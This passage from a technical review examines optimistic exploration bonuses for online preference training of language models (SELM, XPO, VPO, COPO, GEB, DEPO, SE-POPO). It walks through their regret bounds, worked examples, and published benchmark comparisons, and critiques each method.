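SELM's regret provably grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. However, the bound includes a factor of exp(L), where L is the largest allowed absolute value of log(pi / pi_ref). In Xie and colleagues' two-response example with a beta of 0.01, the optimal policy lowers the log probability of the common response by 37.5. L must therefore be at least 37.5, which makes the factor at least 19 quadrillion. The bound is too loose to be useful for the kind of problem optimism is meant to solve.

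### XPO and its guarantee

XPO uses almost the same term, but Xie and colleagues prove a stronger result about it. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, which stays fixed throughout training.
2. Ask a rater to compare them, and add the label to all the earlier ones.
3. Choose the policy that minimises the DPO loss on all the labels, plus alpha times the sum of log pi(y | x) over the reference model's responses collected so far.

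XPO returns the best policy it has produced, which a developer could identify with validation data. If alpha is zero, the loss is the same as in online DPO, and adding the alpha term takes one line of code.

This is optimistic because it raises the value that the policy implies is achievable. In the derivation of SELM, the reward minus the optimal policy's implicit reward equals beta × log Z(x) for every response, which is the best value any policy can achieve after the KL penalty. For any other policy, the same subtraction gives the implied value. Lowering the log probability of the reference model's responses lowers their implicit reward but doesn't change their reward, so the implied value rises.

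In the earlier example of a common response with a reward of 0 and a rare one with a reward of 1, the best achievable value is 0.54 when beta is 0.1. The reference model's implied value for the common response is 0. The optimism term raises this implied value, and would raise it past 0.54 if the labels did not counteract it.

The second response comes from the reference model so that every new response is compared against a fixed standard. Xie and colleagues say that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when beta is small, even if the reference model covers good responses well. In the four-response case, a policy that had moved to gibberish would mostly produce pairs of gibberish, and labels on those pairs would not show that the usual answer is better. The proof also holds if the second response comes from any other fixed source, or from an even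 mixture of all the policies so far.

The guarantee assumes that one of N candidate policies is optimal, that rewards follow the Bradley-Terry model and lie between 0 and R, and that every implicit reward lies between −V and V. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's shortfall after T labels is then at most a constant times

(V + R) × exp(2R) × sqrt( C × log(N T / δ) × log²(T) / T ),

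where C is the coverability of the candidate policies. Ignoring the logarithms, halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels. The bound does not contain exp(1/beta). Xie and colleagues prove it for any sequence of choices with predictable consequences, which includes writing a response one token at a time.

XPO quickly solves the two-response example. Online DPO stays stuck there because the reference model and the optimal policy have the same DPO loss, but XPO's optimism term favors the optimal policy. At a beta of 0.01, the log probability of the common response is about 0 under the reference model and −37.5 under the optimal policy, so XPO switches to the optimal policy after one label. An unlucky label could later switch XPO back to the reference model, but the optimism term grows with every round until XPO returns to the optimal policy.

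The general bound is much looser than this. If we ignore its unspecified constant and set δ to 0.05, it falls below 1/8 in this example only after about 100 million labels, while the guarantee that online DPO fails covers only the first 134,000 rounds. At a beta of 0.005, XPO's bound is the same, but online DPO can stay stuck for 36 billion rounds. So the two theorems together show an advantage for XPO only when beta is extremely small relative to the rewards.

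Large rewards also make the bound worse. If the better response has a reward of 10, exp(2R) is about 485 million. Xie and colleagues note that every guarantee for the Bradley-Terry model grows exponentially with the range of rewards. When two responses have very different rewards, raters almost always choose the same one, so it is hard to estimate the exact size of the difference from their labels.

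The proof also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss. The optimism term makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent may stop elsewhere. Xie and colleagues expect minimisation to get harder as beta approaches zero, and the two-response example shows how this could happen. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, the initial gradient on the rare response's score is proportional to that response's probability, which is about four in a million when beta is 0.01. Gradient descent would therefore barely move at first, even though an exact minimiser switches immediately.

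### VPO and the calibration condition

VPO handles the arbitrary constant in the reward differently. Cen and colleagues choose a calibration distribution over responses, written pi_cal, that stays fixed during training. They consider only reward functions whose average over this distribution is zero. Among these, VPO minimises

loss(r) − sign × alpha × J(r),

where J(r) is the best achievable value under r after the KL penalty. The sign is +1 for online training and −1 for offline training.

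J(r) equals beta × log Z(x), and the reward minus beta × log( pi / pi_ref ) has this value for every response. We can therefore average it over pi_cal instead of over the policy's own responses. The average reward is zero by assumption, which leaves

J(r) = −beta × (average of log( pi(y | x) / pi_ref(y | x) ) over responses from pi_cal).

We can check this on the example with rewards of 0 and 1, using the reference model as pi_cal. Its average reward is 0.01, so the calibrated rewards are −0.01 and 0.99, and the best achievable value falls from 0.54 to 0.53. The formula gives the same answer, because the implicit rewards of −0.54 and 0.46 average −0.53 under the reference model.

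In online training, VPO adds alpha × beta × (average of log pi(y | x) under the calibration distribution pi_cal) to the DPO loss, which pushes the policy away from pi_cal. When pi_cal equals pi_ref, the loss is the same as SELM's. Cen and colleagues interpret both SELM and XPO as VPO with particular choices of pi_cal.

Changing the sign makes the method pessimistic, which suits offline training because no new labels will correct an overestimate. The policy then maximises its value under the least favourable rewards that still fit the labels reasonably well, and the extra term pulls it towards pi_cal. If pi_cal is the distribution of chosen responses in the dataset, the loss resembles DPO-Positive, which prevents DPO from making chosen responses less likely.

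For online training, Cen and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in d known features, with weights whose size is at most B. They prove that regret after T rounds is at most on the order of

exp(2B + B/beta) × sqrt(κ × d × T),

where κ is the largest ratio of pi_cal to pi_ref. If B is 1 and beta is 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000. Even with a single feature and κ equal to 1, the bound on average regret falls below 1 only after about 26 billion rounds. Wang and colleagues' bound for greedy sampling is also uninformative for billions of rounds at this beta, so VPO's theorem does not establish an advantage over passive exploration. The exponential dependence on 1/beta may be partly due to how VPO collects data, since it draws both responses from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues warn against.

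### COPO and coin-flip counts

The terms in SELM, XPO and VPO depend only on probabilities that language models assign to responses. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, object that such probabilities do not measure confidence in the reward. (This is a different group from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic.) Their method, COPO, starts from an upper confidence bound, the highest value that a policy could plausibly have given the labels. For rewards that are linear in known features, this is

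estimated reward − beta × KL(pi, pi_ref) + ξ × sqrt( mᵀ (S + lambda I)⁻¹ m ),

where m is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, S summarises the feature differences between labelled responses, and ξ sets the width of the confidence bound. The last term is the same kind of feature distance that APO uses to select pairs, but here it rewards the policy for writing responses unlike those in the data.

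If every pair of prompt and response has its own separate feature, the distance reduces to a count. The bonus for a pair that has appeared N times is

1 / sqrt(N + lambda).

The average of this bonus equals the feature distance only if the policy always gives the same response to a single prompt, though Bai and colleagues state the equality without this condition. If the policy gives two responses equally often and N + lambda is 1 for both, the feature distance is 0.71 and the average bonus is 1.

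They also prove a regret bound that grows with the square root of T and does not contain exp(1/beta). The proof appears to have a gap. It relies on the bonuses shrinking as labels accumulate, but S grows only when the two compared responses have different features. A policy that wrote the same response twice in every round would leave S, and therefore the bonus, unchanged.

Exact counts are useless for a language model, because it rarely writes the same long response twice. COPO estimates them with random coin flips:

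1. Each time a response appears in the data, flip 20 coins and record each result as 1 or −1.
2. Train a small network to predict the 20 results from the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response.
3. Average the squares of the network's 20 outputs. This estimates 1/N, and its square root is the bonus.

This works because fair coin flips are unpredictable. If a response appears once, the best the network can do is memorise its flips, and the square of 1 or −1 is 1. If it appears four times, with new flips each time, the best prediction for each coin is the average of the four results, whose expected square is 1/4. The bonus is the square root of that, 1/2, which equals 1/sqrt(n) for a response seen n = 4 times. Similar responses have similar representations, so a paraphrase of a common answer also gets a low bonus. For a response unlike any in the training data, there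 are no flips to learn from, so the bonus depends on how the network extrapolates.

Suppose raters have seen each of the two familiar answers in the four-response case 100 times, and lambda is 0.01, as in COPO's experiments. Each familiar answer gets a bonus of 0.1, while the excellent answer and gibberish each get 10. The average bonus is 1.09 for the policy that stays with familiar answers and 5.05 for both the policy that moves to the excellent answer and the one that moves to gibberish. COPO's bonus cannot exceed 10, whereas the incentive in SELM's term is unlimited, but neither favors a good new answer over a bad one.

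### Where the implementations depart from the theory

All four groups trained language models with procedures that differ from the ones they analysed.

| Method | Pair compared in the theory | Pair used in the experiments | Other changes in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELM | One response from the current policy, one from the reference model | Best and worst of one new response and two from a fixed dataset | A few large batches |
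| XPO | One response from the current policy, one from the fixed reference model | Two responses from the current policy | Three large batches; alpha of 0.00001, then 0.000005, then 0 |
| VPO | Two responses from the current policy | The same in one experiment; an iterative procedure like SELM's in another | In the first experiment, the optimism term uses a growing store of labelled responses |
| COPO | Two responses from the previous policy | Best and worst of one new response and two from a fixed dataset | No randomness in sampling; lambda of 0.01 instead of 4 |

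SELM and COPO use a small reward model to rank each new response against the two already in the dataset, and keep only the best and worst of the three for training. If the new response ranks second, it contributes nothing to the DPO loss, however unusual it is. The dataset's responses also expose the policy to answers it might not have generated, so some of the benefit of wider coverage would occur even without optimism.

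SELM and COPO also replace the reference model with the latest policy after each batch. The KL penalty then limits each step but not the total distance from the starting model, and SELM's optimism term pushes the policy away from its most recent responses instead of the starting model's. Zhang and colleagues include this replacement in the algorithm they analyse, but their regret bound compares every round with a single optimal policy, even though the optimal policy depends on the reference model.

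In XPO's experiment, both responses are drawn from the current policy. This makes no difference in the first batch, when the current policy is still the reference model. In the third batch, alpha is zero, so the training loss is ordinary DPO. Only the second batch combines optimism with the kind of sampling that Xie and colleagues warn against. They limit log(pi / pi_ref) to between −500 and 500 in the optimism term to keep training stable. With a beta of 0.1, this allows implicit rewards as large as 50, so it prevents only extreme changes.

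VPO's theory requires a calibration distribution that does not depend on the algorithm, but in its first online experiment the optimism term uses responses that the policy produced earlier. This change may be sensible, since it pushes the policy away from responses that already have labels, but the regret bound no longer applies.

None of the groups could set alpha using the formulas their theorems require, because those formulas depend on quantities, such as coverability, that nobody can measure for a language model. Zhang and colleagues tried four values and chose the one that gave the highest reward on held-out prompts, which was 0.001 for one model and 0.0001 for the other.

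COPO departs furthest from exploring through a random policy. It generates new responses at a temperature of zero, so the model always picks its most probable next token. A bonus that raises the probability of an unusual response from 1% to 30% would not affect the next batch if the model still wrote another response at temperature zero. The counting network also appears to train on each batch of new responses before COPO computes their bonuses. The bonus would then favour the less typical responses in that batch, which the model has already written.

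## Whether optimism bonuses reach new responses and improve models

SELM, XPO, VPO and COPO add bonuses meant to lead the model to responses that raters have not yet judged. Li and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that the theory behind SELM and VPO does not produce optimism. When they ran SELM, XPO and VPO in the same set-up with two starting models, none of the three beat plain iterative DPO on both models. Their own bonus beat it on both, by 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points. The gains originally reported for the other methods are of a similar size, and much of those gains could be ordinary variation between training runs.

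### When a bonus counts as optimistic

Li and colleagues call a bonus optimistic if it gives more encouragement to responses that have appeared less often. In symbols,

∂/∂pi_s(y | x) [ ∂bonus / ∂pi(y | x) ] < 0,

where pi_s is the combination of all the policies that have produced data so far. The inner derivative is the incentive to make response y more likely, and the condition requires this incentive to fall as y becomes more common in the data.

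For a language model, pi_s is impossible to compute, so Li and colleagues substitute the reference model. The condition is then easy to check, but it depends on how rare a response was at the start rather than how uncertain its reward is now. In the four-response case from the previous section, the gibberish response would still count as unexplored after raters had rejected it a hundred times.

### Why the basic bonus does nothing under a KL penalty

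Li and colleagues criticise a bonus equal to the best value any policy could achieve under the estimated reward, after the KL penalty. They prove that adding this bonus to the reward model's training does not change the resulting policies.

The cause is the same arbitrary constant that made SELM's simplest version unworkable. In the earlier example with rewards of 0 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, adding 5 to both rewards raises the best achievable value from 0.54 to 5.54 without changing the fit to the labels or the optimal policy. Substituting DPO's implicit reward for the reward in the proof makes the bonus zero for every policy, leaving the ordinary DPO loss.

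This is a problem for the bonus as Li and colleagues define it, but SELM and VPO avoid it. Zhang and colleagues subtract a baseline, Cen and colleagues impose a zero-average condition, and both methods cancel the constant. In the example, SELM's bonus is 0.53 whether or not we add 5 to both rewards.

Li and colleagues discuss both fixes in an appendix. They object that VPO's implementation replaces the calibration distribution with rejected responses, whose average reward is not zero. This objection seems weak, because VPO's condition restricts the rewards, not the distribution, and for any fixed set of responses we can shift the rewards until they average zero. Rejected responses depart from the theory instead because they depend on the raters' choices and so are not fixed in advance.

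The term SELM actually adds to the DPO loss also meets the optimism condition. Li and colleagues count the implemented versions of SELM, XPO and VPO as special cases of their bonus, and accept that these versions have worked in practice. So their lemma corrects a simplified account of these methods and gives no reason to expect the training losses to fail.

### Other penalties

Some training methods replace the KL penalty with another measure of distance from the reference model. Li and colleagues study a family that includes the usual KL penalty, the Hellinger distance and forward KL, which is KL(pi_ref, pi). They prove that the basic bonus pulls the policy back towards the reference model for every member of this family except the usual KL penalty.

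With forward KL, for example, the basic bonus is −KL(pi_ref, pi) when beta is 1, so it is highest for a policy that has not moved from the reference model. In the four-response case, the bonus is 0 for the reference model, −0.20 for the policy that stays with familiar answers, and −0.62 for the policies that move to the excellent answer or to gibberish.

Li and colleagues argue that the fixes in SELM, XPO and VPO work only for the usual KL penalty, but SELM's baseline appears to work for other penalties too. It makes the bonus the largest amount by which any policy's average reward can exceed the reference model's, after subtracting the penalty. The reference model scores zero, so the bonus is never negative, and it is positive whenever the best policy differs from the reference model. With forward KL, the three bonuses in the four-response case become 0, 0.31 and 0.97, reversing their order.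 The pull towards the reference model therefore also comes from how the proof fixes the constant.

### The general exploratory bonus

The replacement that Li and colleagues propose, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), makes the optimism condition part of the design. Under the usual KL penalty, and ignoring constants, it is

beta × (average of u(x, y) over responses from pi_ref),

where u is a positive function that falls as pi(y | x) rises. The term in SELM and XPO corresponds to u = 1 − log pi. Li and colleagues test three other choices, which amount to bonuses of −pi, 1/pi and arctanh(1 − pi).

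All of these make the reference model's responses less likely, but they weight the responses differently. SELM's term lowers the log probability of every sampled response with equal weight. The weight from −pi is proportional to the response's probability, so it acts mainly on responses that are still likely under the policy, while 1/pi gives the most weight to responses that are already unlikely.

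These differences would be enormous for complete responses. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 60%, the whole response has a probability of about 4 × 10^−45. The bonus −pi would then have no measurable effect, and 1/pi would overwhelm the rest of the loss. The experiments presumably rescale the probability, perhaps by averaging over tokens, so the theorem does not exactly describe the method tested.

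Li and colleagues also apply the bonus only to rejected responses, as several earlier implementations do. On Mistral, this restriction raised the win rate of the −pi version from 79.8% to 81.0%. They justify it by arguing that rejected responses lie in regions the reference model rarely visits. But the bonus lowers the probability of the responses it is applied to, so if that were true, it would suppress the responses it is supposed to encourage. A simpler explanation is that the bonus strengthens DPO's existing push against rejected responses, which could improve a model without leading to new responses.

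### Changes in what the model writes

Some direct evidence indicates that the bonus changes which responses the model samples. In the last round of training, policies trained with GEB generated more responses with a low probability under the reference model than policies trained with DPO did.

The responses were hardly more varied, though. Li and colleagues found that 84.2% of four-word sequences were distinct for DPO, compared with 84.2% to 84.5% for the three versions of GEB. The share of distinct single words rose from 1.89% to at most 1.92%. GEB seems to have moved the policy somewhat further from the reference model without making it explore a much wider range of responses.

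GEB also did not lead to gibberish. GPT-4 rated the responses from 0 for fully coherent to 3 for complete nonsense, and the averages were 1.24 for DPO and 1.08, 1.32 and 1.19 for the three versions of GEB. One reason may be that the bonuses were tiny. Performance was stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth the size of the main loss. Larger bonuses made the model worse, and smaller ones gave the same results as DPO.

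### Published gains on chat benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues report that SELM raised the score of Zephyr-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model with no prior preference training, by 16.24 points on the version of AlpacaEval 2.0 that corrects for response length. Iterative DPO raised the same model's score by 14.18 points, so optimism accounts for at most 2.06 points of SELM's gain. Both methods began with an ordinary round of DPO, which supplied 7.40 points of each gain.

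Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings for iterative DPO and then reused them for SELM, which made the comparison fair to DPO in that respect. They used PairRM, a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, as the rater. In direct comparisons using Zephyr, SELM also beat iterative DPO trained on twice as much data.

The next table compares three methods with iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0. The last three columns show each method's lead over iterative DPO after each round of training.

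| Method and starting model | DPO, final | With bonus, final | Lead after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, Zephyr 7B | 22.19 | 24.25 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 2.06 |
| SELM, Llama-3 8B Instruct | 33.17 | 34.67 | 0.20 | −0.38 | 1.50 |
| XPO, Llama-3 8B SFT | 27.33 | 29.35 | −1.13 | 0.97 | 2.02 |
| COPO, Zephyr 7B | 22.19 | 26.91 | 5.90 | 5.09 | 4.72 |
| COPO, Llama-3 8B Instruct | 33.17 | 35.54 | 2.79 | 0.39 | 2.37 |

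The first round helps check whether exploration caused the gains. Both methods start by sampling from the same model, so the bonus cannot yet have changed which responses the rater sees. Any lead at the end of that round must come from the effect of a different loss on similar data, differences in the set-up, or chance.

With both models, COPO's lead was largest after the first round, so better data collection cannot explain most of it. Bai and colleagues also seem to have copied the DPO and SELM results instead of retraining those baselines, because their AlpacaEval figures, including response lengths, match those in the SELM paper to the last decimal. If so, small differences in software or evaluation could contribute to the gap. Bai and colleagues report a gain from 22.19 to 27.21 for Zephyr, but 27.21 is COPO's score after the second round, and the score fell to 26.91 after the third.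 They link this fall to longer responses and suggest that the exploration term may encourage length, because a longer response can look new.

The SELM and XPO results are more consistent with the idea that exploration helps, as neither method had a meaningful lead after the first round and both were about 2 points ahead by the end. XPO no longer used its bonus in the third round, so its final lead could reflect better responses collected by the second-round policy.

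But Xie and colleagues warn that scores can vary by 3 to 4 points between training runs, and neither method's final lead exceeds that. In the SELM experiment with Llama-3, DPO peaked at 33.91 in the second round and then fell, so SELM finished only 0.76 points above DPO's best score. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversation out of 10, SELM finished 0.15 points ahead with Zephyr and 0.07 ahead with Llama-3.

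XPO also scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard (27.2 compared with 24.9) and solved more grade-school mathematics problems (76.0% compared with 72.9%). Xie and colleagues emphasise that XPO performed about as well as an existing model trained on four times as many generated responses. That model scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. However, their DPO baseline also outscored that model on Arena-Hard and used as few responses as XPO, so most of this saving does not depend on optimism.

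### A comparison in a single set-up

Li and colleagues compare the methods more directly, because they trained each one with the same prompts, rater and starting models. Each run had three rounds and used prompts from UltraFeedback, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. For the main test, they sampled 64 responses to each held-out prompt and measured how often the trained model beat the starting model. The table gives the win rates under the usual KL penalty, in per cent.

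| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB, −pi | 81.00 | 74.34 |
| GEB, 1/pi | 80.00 | 74.76 |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − pi) | 79.71 | 74.98 |

SELM was worse than DPO on Mistral, while XPO and VPO were worse on Llama-3. These differences are so small that the ranking of the earlier methods is probably not very informative. Their bonuses are also closely related, so if optimism helped reliably, we would expect their results to improve or worsen together.

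GEB had an advantage in this table because Li and colleagues tried several bonus weights and reported the best one, while plain DPO has no such weight to tune. If a bonus had no effect and scores had a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, picking the best of five runs would still raise the score by about 1.2 points on average.

Li and colleagues then repeated the DPO and GEB experiments five times. On Mistral, the average win rate was 77.5% for DPO and between 79.6% and 80.6% for the three versions of GEB. On Llama-3, it was 72.9% for DPO and between 73.9% and 74.6% for GEB. Across all the penalties and models, GEB had the higher average in all 18 comparisons, 13 of them statistically significant at the 5% level. So GEB probably improves slightly on DPO when a reward model is the judge. They did not repeat the SELM, XPO and VPO runs, so it is much less certain that GEB is better than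 those methods.

The results were less consistent with a different judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compared the responses, Llama-3 scored 25.7 with DPO and 28.3, 26.1 and 24.9 with the three versions of GEB. The version that scored below DPO had the highest win rate on the main test. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all three versions were more accurate than DPO, scoring 69.2%, 68.4% and 71.0% against its 67.6%.

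The experiments also included the basic bonus from the lemma. Under the usual KL penalty, its results were identical to DPO's, as the proof implies. With the Hellinger distance and forward KL, it was worse than DPO in three of four cases. The choice of penalty affected results far more than any bonus did. On Mistral, DPO's win rate was 78.4% with the usual KL penalty, 72.7% with the Hellinger distance and 51.1% with forward KL.

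### A bonus based on past comparisons

Apart from COPO's, these bonuses depend only on the probabilities that models give to responses. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that developed SELM) bases its bonus on the comparisons that raters have already made. Its method, DEPO, averages a language model's internal representation over each response and compresses the result to 512 numbers. It then measures how much a new pair differs from earlier ones, using the same feature distance as APO.

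For a current response y and a comparison response y', the bonus is the average of

sigma( implicit reward of y − implicit reward of y' + b ),

where b is proportional to the feature distance. If b is zero, this is the bonus used by POPO, an earlier method from *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* (2025).

After three rounds of training on Llama-3 8B, DEPO scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 40.1 for POPO, 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO. XPO's 2.1-point lead over DPO nearly matches the one Xie and colleagues found, which makes it less likely that their result was due to chance. The methods were closer when the training reward model judged responses to held-out prompts, with win rates of 74.1% for DEPO and 72.5% for DPO.

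The feature distance probably did not cause DEPO's lead over POPO. In theory, the bonus rewards the policy for writing responses with a large b. To avoid sampling new responses at every training step, the practical version evaluates the bonus only on pairs that already have labels. For these pairs b is a fixed number, so it can affect training only by changing how much each pair counts. In the main experiments, b is about 0.02 for a typical pair, and adding 0.02 inside the logistic function changes that pair's weight in the bonus by at most 2%.

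The regret bound does not show an advantage either. Without further assumptions, the part due to exploration grows as d × sqrt(T), where d is the number of features. If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space with a strength of at least γ, it grows as sqrt(d × T / γ), which Zhang, Tang and colleagues present as an improvement. But they assume that each pair's feature vector has a length of at most 1. The strengths in d separate directions then add up to at most 1, so γ cannot exceed 1/d. Substituting 1/d for γ gives d × sqrt(T) again, and any smaller γ makes the new bound larger, so apart from logarithmic factors it is never tighter than the original.

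They also report that DEPO's comparisons covered more of the feature space than DPO's. The effective dimension, which measures how evenly the data spread over the 512 directions, was 81% of the maximum for DEPO and 73% for DPO. In the same table, however, only ten directions account for 59% of DEPO's variation, which would limit its effective dimension to at most 29, or about 6% of the maximum. At least one of these figures must be wrong or based on a different definition from the paper's.

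DEPO was sensitive to the weight of the bonus. Doubling the weight lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval prompts from 92.8% to 89.6%, below DPO's 91.2%. Using a tenth of the original weight gave 90.2%, also below DPO, even though a very small bonus should give nearly the same results as DPO. This suggests that win rates differ between runs by a point or more for reasons unrelated to the bonus, which exceeds the reported spread of about 0.4 to 0.7 points.

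### Problems where good answers are rare

If bonuses help by finding rare responses, gains should be larger on tasks where the starting model usually fails. To test this, Li and colleagues took about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed roughly 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. They then trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, as judged by a program.

The results below are pass@16 scores, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

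| Test | DPO | GEB, −pi | GEB, 1/pi | GEB, arctanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.80 | 92.80 | 93.00 | 92.80 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.78 | 64.59 | 65.78 | 64.59 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.23 | 28.23 | 29.48 | 29.38 |
| Average | 56.94 | 61.87 | 62.75 | 62.26 |

The average gain of 5 to 6 points is about three times the average gain on ordinary requests under the same penalty. The AIME result is weak evidence by itself, because the test has only 30 problems and 5 points equals one and a half problems. OlympiadBench is larger, and the gains there were 6.8 to 8 points.

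One plausible reason for the larger gains is that correct answers are rare. A problem that the starting model solves in 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of passing the filter, while one that it solves half the time has a 25% chance. Plain sampling will find few correct answers to the harder problems, leaving more room for exploration to help. Labels from a program are also more reliable than a reward model's score for a chat response, so an unusual answer that scores well is more likely to be actually good.

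The choice of measure may explain part of the difference, because pass@16 rewards variety. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others scores 50% with either one attempt or 16. A model that solves each problem in 10% of attempts would score 10% with one attempt but 81% with 16. DPO tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers, so a bonus that counteracts this could raise pass@16 without improving single-attempt accuracy. Li and colleagues do not report single-attempt accuracy for this experiment.

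The training pairs also limit what the result can show about new abilities. Each pair needs a correct answer, so problems the model never solves contribute no pairs. The gains came from problems the model solved only occasionally.

Li and colleagues also built an artificial problem with 1,000 possible actions, where the best action was very unlikely to be chosen at first. Over 5,000 updates with 32 pairs each, DPO settled on a worse action without ever trying the best one, while all three versions of GEB found the best action. This shows the mechanism can work, but with only 1,000 actions, probability taken from the common ones soon reaches all the rest. A language model has vastly more possible responses, most of them useless.

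Zhang, Tang and colleagues found a different pattern in programming. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on problems from LiveCodeBench, labeling whichever of two programs passed more tests as the preferred one. Compared with DPO, DEPO raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 57.6% to 62.5% on easy problems and from 14.5% to 18.8% on medium ones, but only from 8.7% to 9.7% on hard ones. XPO was less than 1 point ahead of DPO at every level. Rarity alone doesn't seem to determine the benefit, since the hard problems gained the fewest percentage points. Exploration may help most when good answers are too rare for plain sampling to find quickly but common enough for the model to write some during training.

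## Choosing the response to compare against

Exploration bonuses change which responses a model writes, but raters judge each response only against another one. How much a label reveals therefore depends on the opponent. Researchers have used four sources for the second response:

- The fixed reference model supplies the second response in XPO's theory and in the greedy algorithm of Wu, Yang and colleagues.
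- The current model writes both responses in online DPO and VPO. The two are usually close in quality, but they grow more alike as the policy settles on one answer.
- An earlier checkpoint, usually the policy from the previous round, is close to the current model without being identical to it.
- A periodically updated sampler is a saved copy of the policy that writes the second response for many rounds, until a newer copy replaces it.

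### What a lopsided comparison reveals

Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising a response's reward by 1 increases its chance of beating an equally good opponent from 50% to 73%. If the response's reward is already 8 higher than its opponent's, the same increase raises its chance of winning by only about 0.02 percentage points. In 10,000 comparisons, it would lose about three times before the increase and once after, so even that many labels might not reveal the difference.

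The information a label gives about the reward gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response beats the other. This is also the slope of the logistic function at that gap. The last column of the table shows how many labels it takes to measure a gap as accurately as one label does when the two responses have equal rewards.

| Current lead over the opponent | Chance of winning | Change from 1 more point of reward | Labels needed |
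|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.23 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.07 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.01 | 14 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0002 | 746 |

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential factors in earlier guarantees to this slope. The earlier proofs first bound the error in predicted preferences, then divide by the slope to bound the error in rewards. If rewards span a range of R, the slope can be as low as about exp(−R), so a small error in preferences can correspond to an error in rewards about exp(R) times as large. Chen and colleagues argue that this exponential dependence comes from comparing the wrong responses, whereas Xie and colleagues had called it an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model.

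Much of the theory assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem. The slope then never falls below 79% of its maximum, so comparing against a response from the reference model is nearly as informative as comparing against any other. Wu, Yang and colleagues' guarantee for greedy sampling relies on this assumption, so it doesn't show that the reference model remains a good choice when rewards vary more.

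### How both standard choices can fail

VPO draws both responses from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues warned against. Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that VPO can stay far from the best policy for a very long time. In their example, response A has a reward of 1, responses B and C have a reward of 0, and the reference model produces all three equally often.

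VPO favours rewards under which some policy does much better than its calibration distribution. Suppose this distribution mostly gives A. Until a label involves A, the optimistic estimate gives A the lowest possible reward and at least one of the others the highest. The policy then gives A with probability at most exp(−R/beta), so the rater keeps comparing B with C, and those labels give no information about A. With probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least 1/2 short of the best policy for exp(R/beta)/2 rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds if R is 1 and beta is 0.1.

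The reference model covers every response well here, so the optimism itself causes the failure. But the proof requires a calibration distribution that puts more than half its probability on the best response. It does not apply if VPO calibrates against the reference model, as SELM and XPO do.

Drawing the second response from the reference model leads to a different failure. Suppose A, B and C now have rewards of 0, 8 and 6, and the reference model produces A 99.8% of the time and B and C 0.1% of the time each. B beats A in 99.97% of comparisons and C beats A in 99.75%, so both will usually win every comparison with A that the rater makes. The optimistic estimate then gives B and C the same maximum reward, and the policy splits its responses between them. At a beta of 0.1, this policy's KL-regularized objective is about 0.93 lower than the best policy's.

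Li and Yan prove that this failure can last for 1,000 rounds in this case, with a probability of at least 1/64. In general, the number of rounds it can last is either exp(R)/2 or the factor by which the reference model under-represents the good responses, whichever is smaller. Comparing B and C directly would be far more informative, because B would win 88% of the time. Their result is compatible with XPO's guarantee, which contains a factor of exp(2R).

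### Replacing the opponent at intervals

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, keeps the opponent close to the current policy by replacing it periodically:

1. The reference model serves as the first sampler.
2. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the sampler writes the other. The policy then trains on the labels with the DPO loss and an exploration bonus.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, a random mixture of the policies from that interval becomes the new sampler. Training restarts from the reference model.
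4. The last interval produces the final policy.

SE-POPO uses the bonus from POPO, the routine it runs in each interval. The bonus equals the win rate that the policy would have against the sampler if the policy's implicit rewards were correct. Bonuses based on reward encourage the policy to pursue large rewards even where comparisons can hardly distinguish them, whereas SE-POPO's bonus encourages only a higher win rate against the sampler, which labels can measure.

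Within an interval, Chen and colleagues bound the preference regret, the total shortfall in win rate against the sampler compared with the best policy. Apart from a term for the KL penalty, the bound grows roughly with sqrt(d × T), where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds, and it does not contain exp(R). They then convert this into a bound on reward. If a response is at most 1 point better than its opponent, its reward falls short of the best response's by at most

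20 × R × (its shortfall in win rate).

This conversion fails if the response is more than 1 point better than its opponent. But in that case the policy has already improved on the sampler, and a later interval can use that policy as the opponent.

Suppose that the reference model's responses have a reward of 0, the best response has a reward of 8, and each interval ends with a win rate 10 percentage points below the best possible one. The policy would improve as follows:

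| Interval | Opponent's reward | Best possible win rate | Win rate reached | Reward reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.97% | 89.97% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 99.7% | 89.7% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 97.4% | 87.4% | 6.3 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 84.6% | 74.6% | 7.4 |

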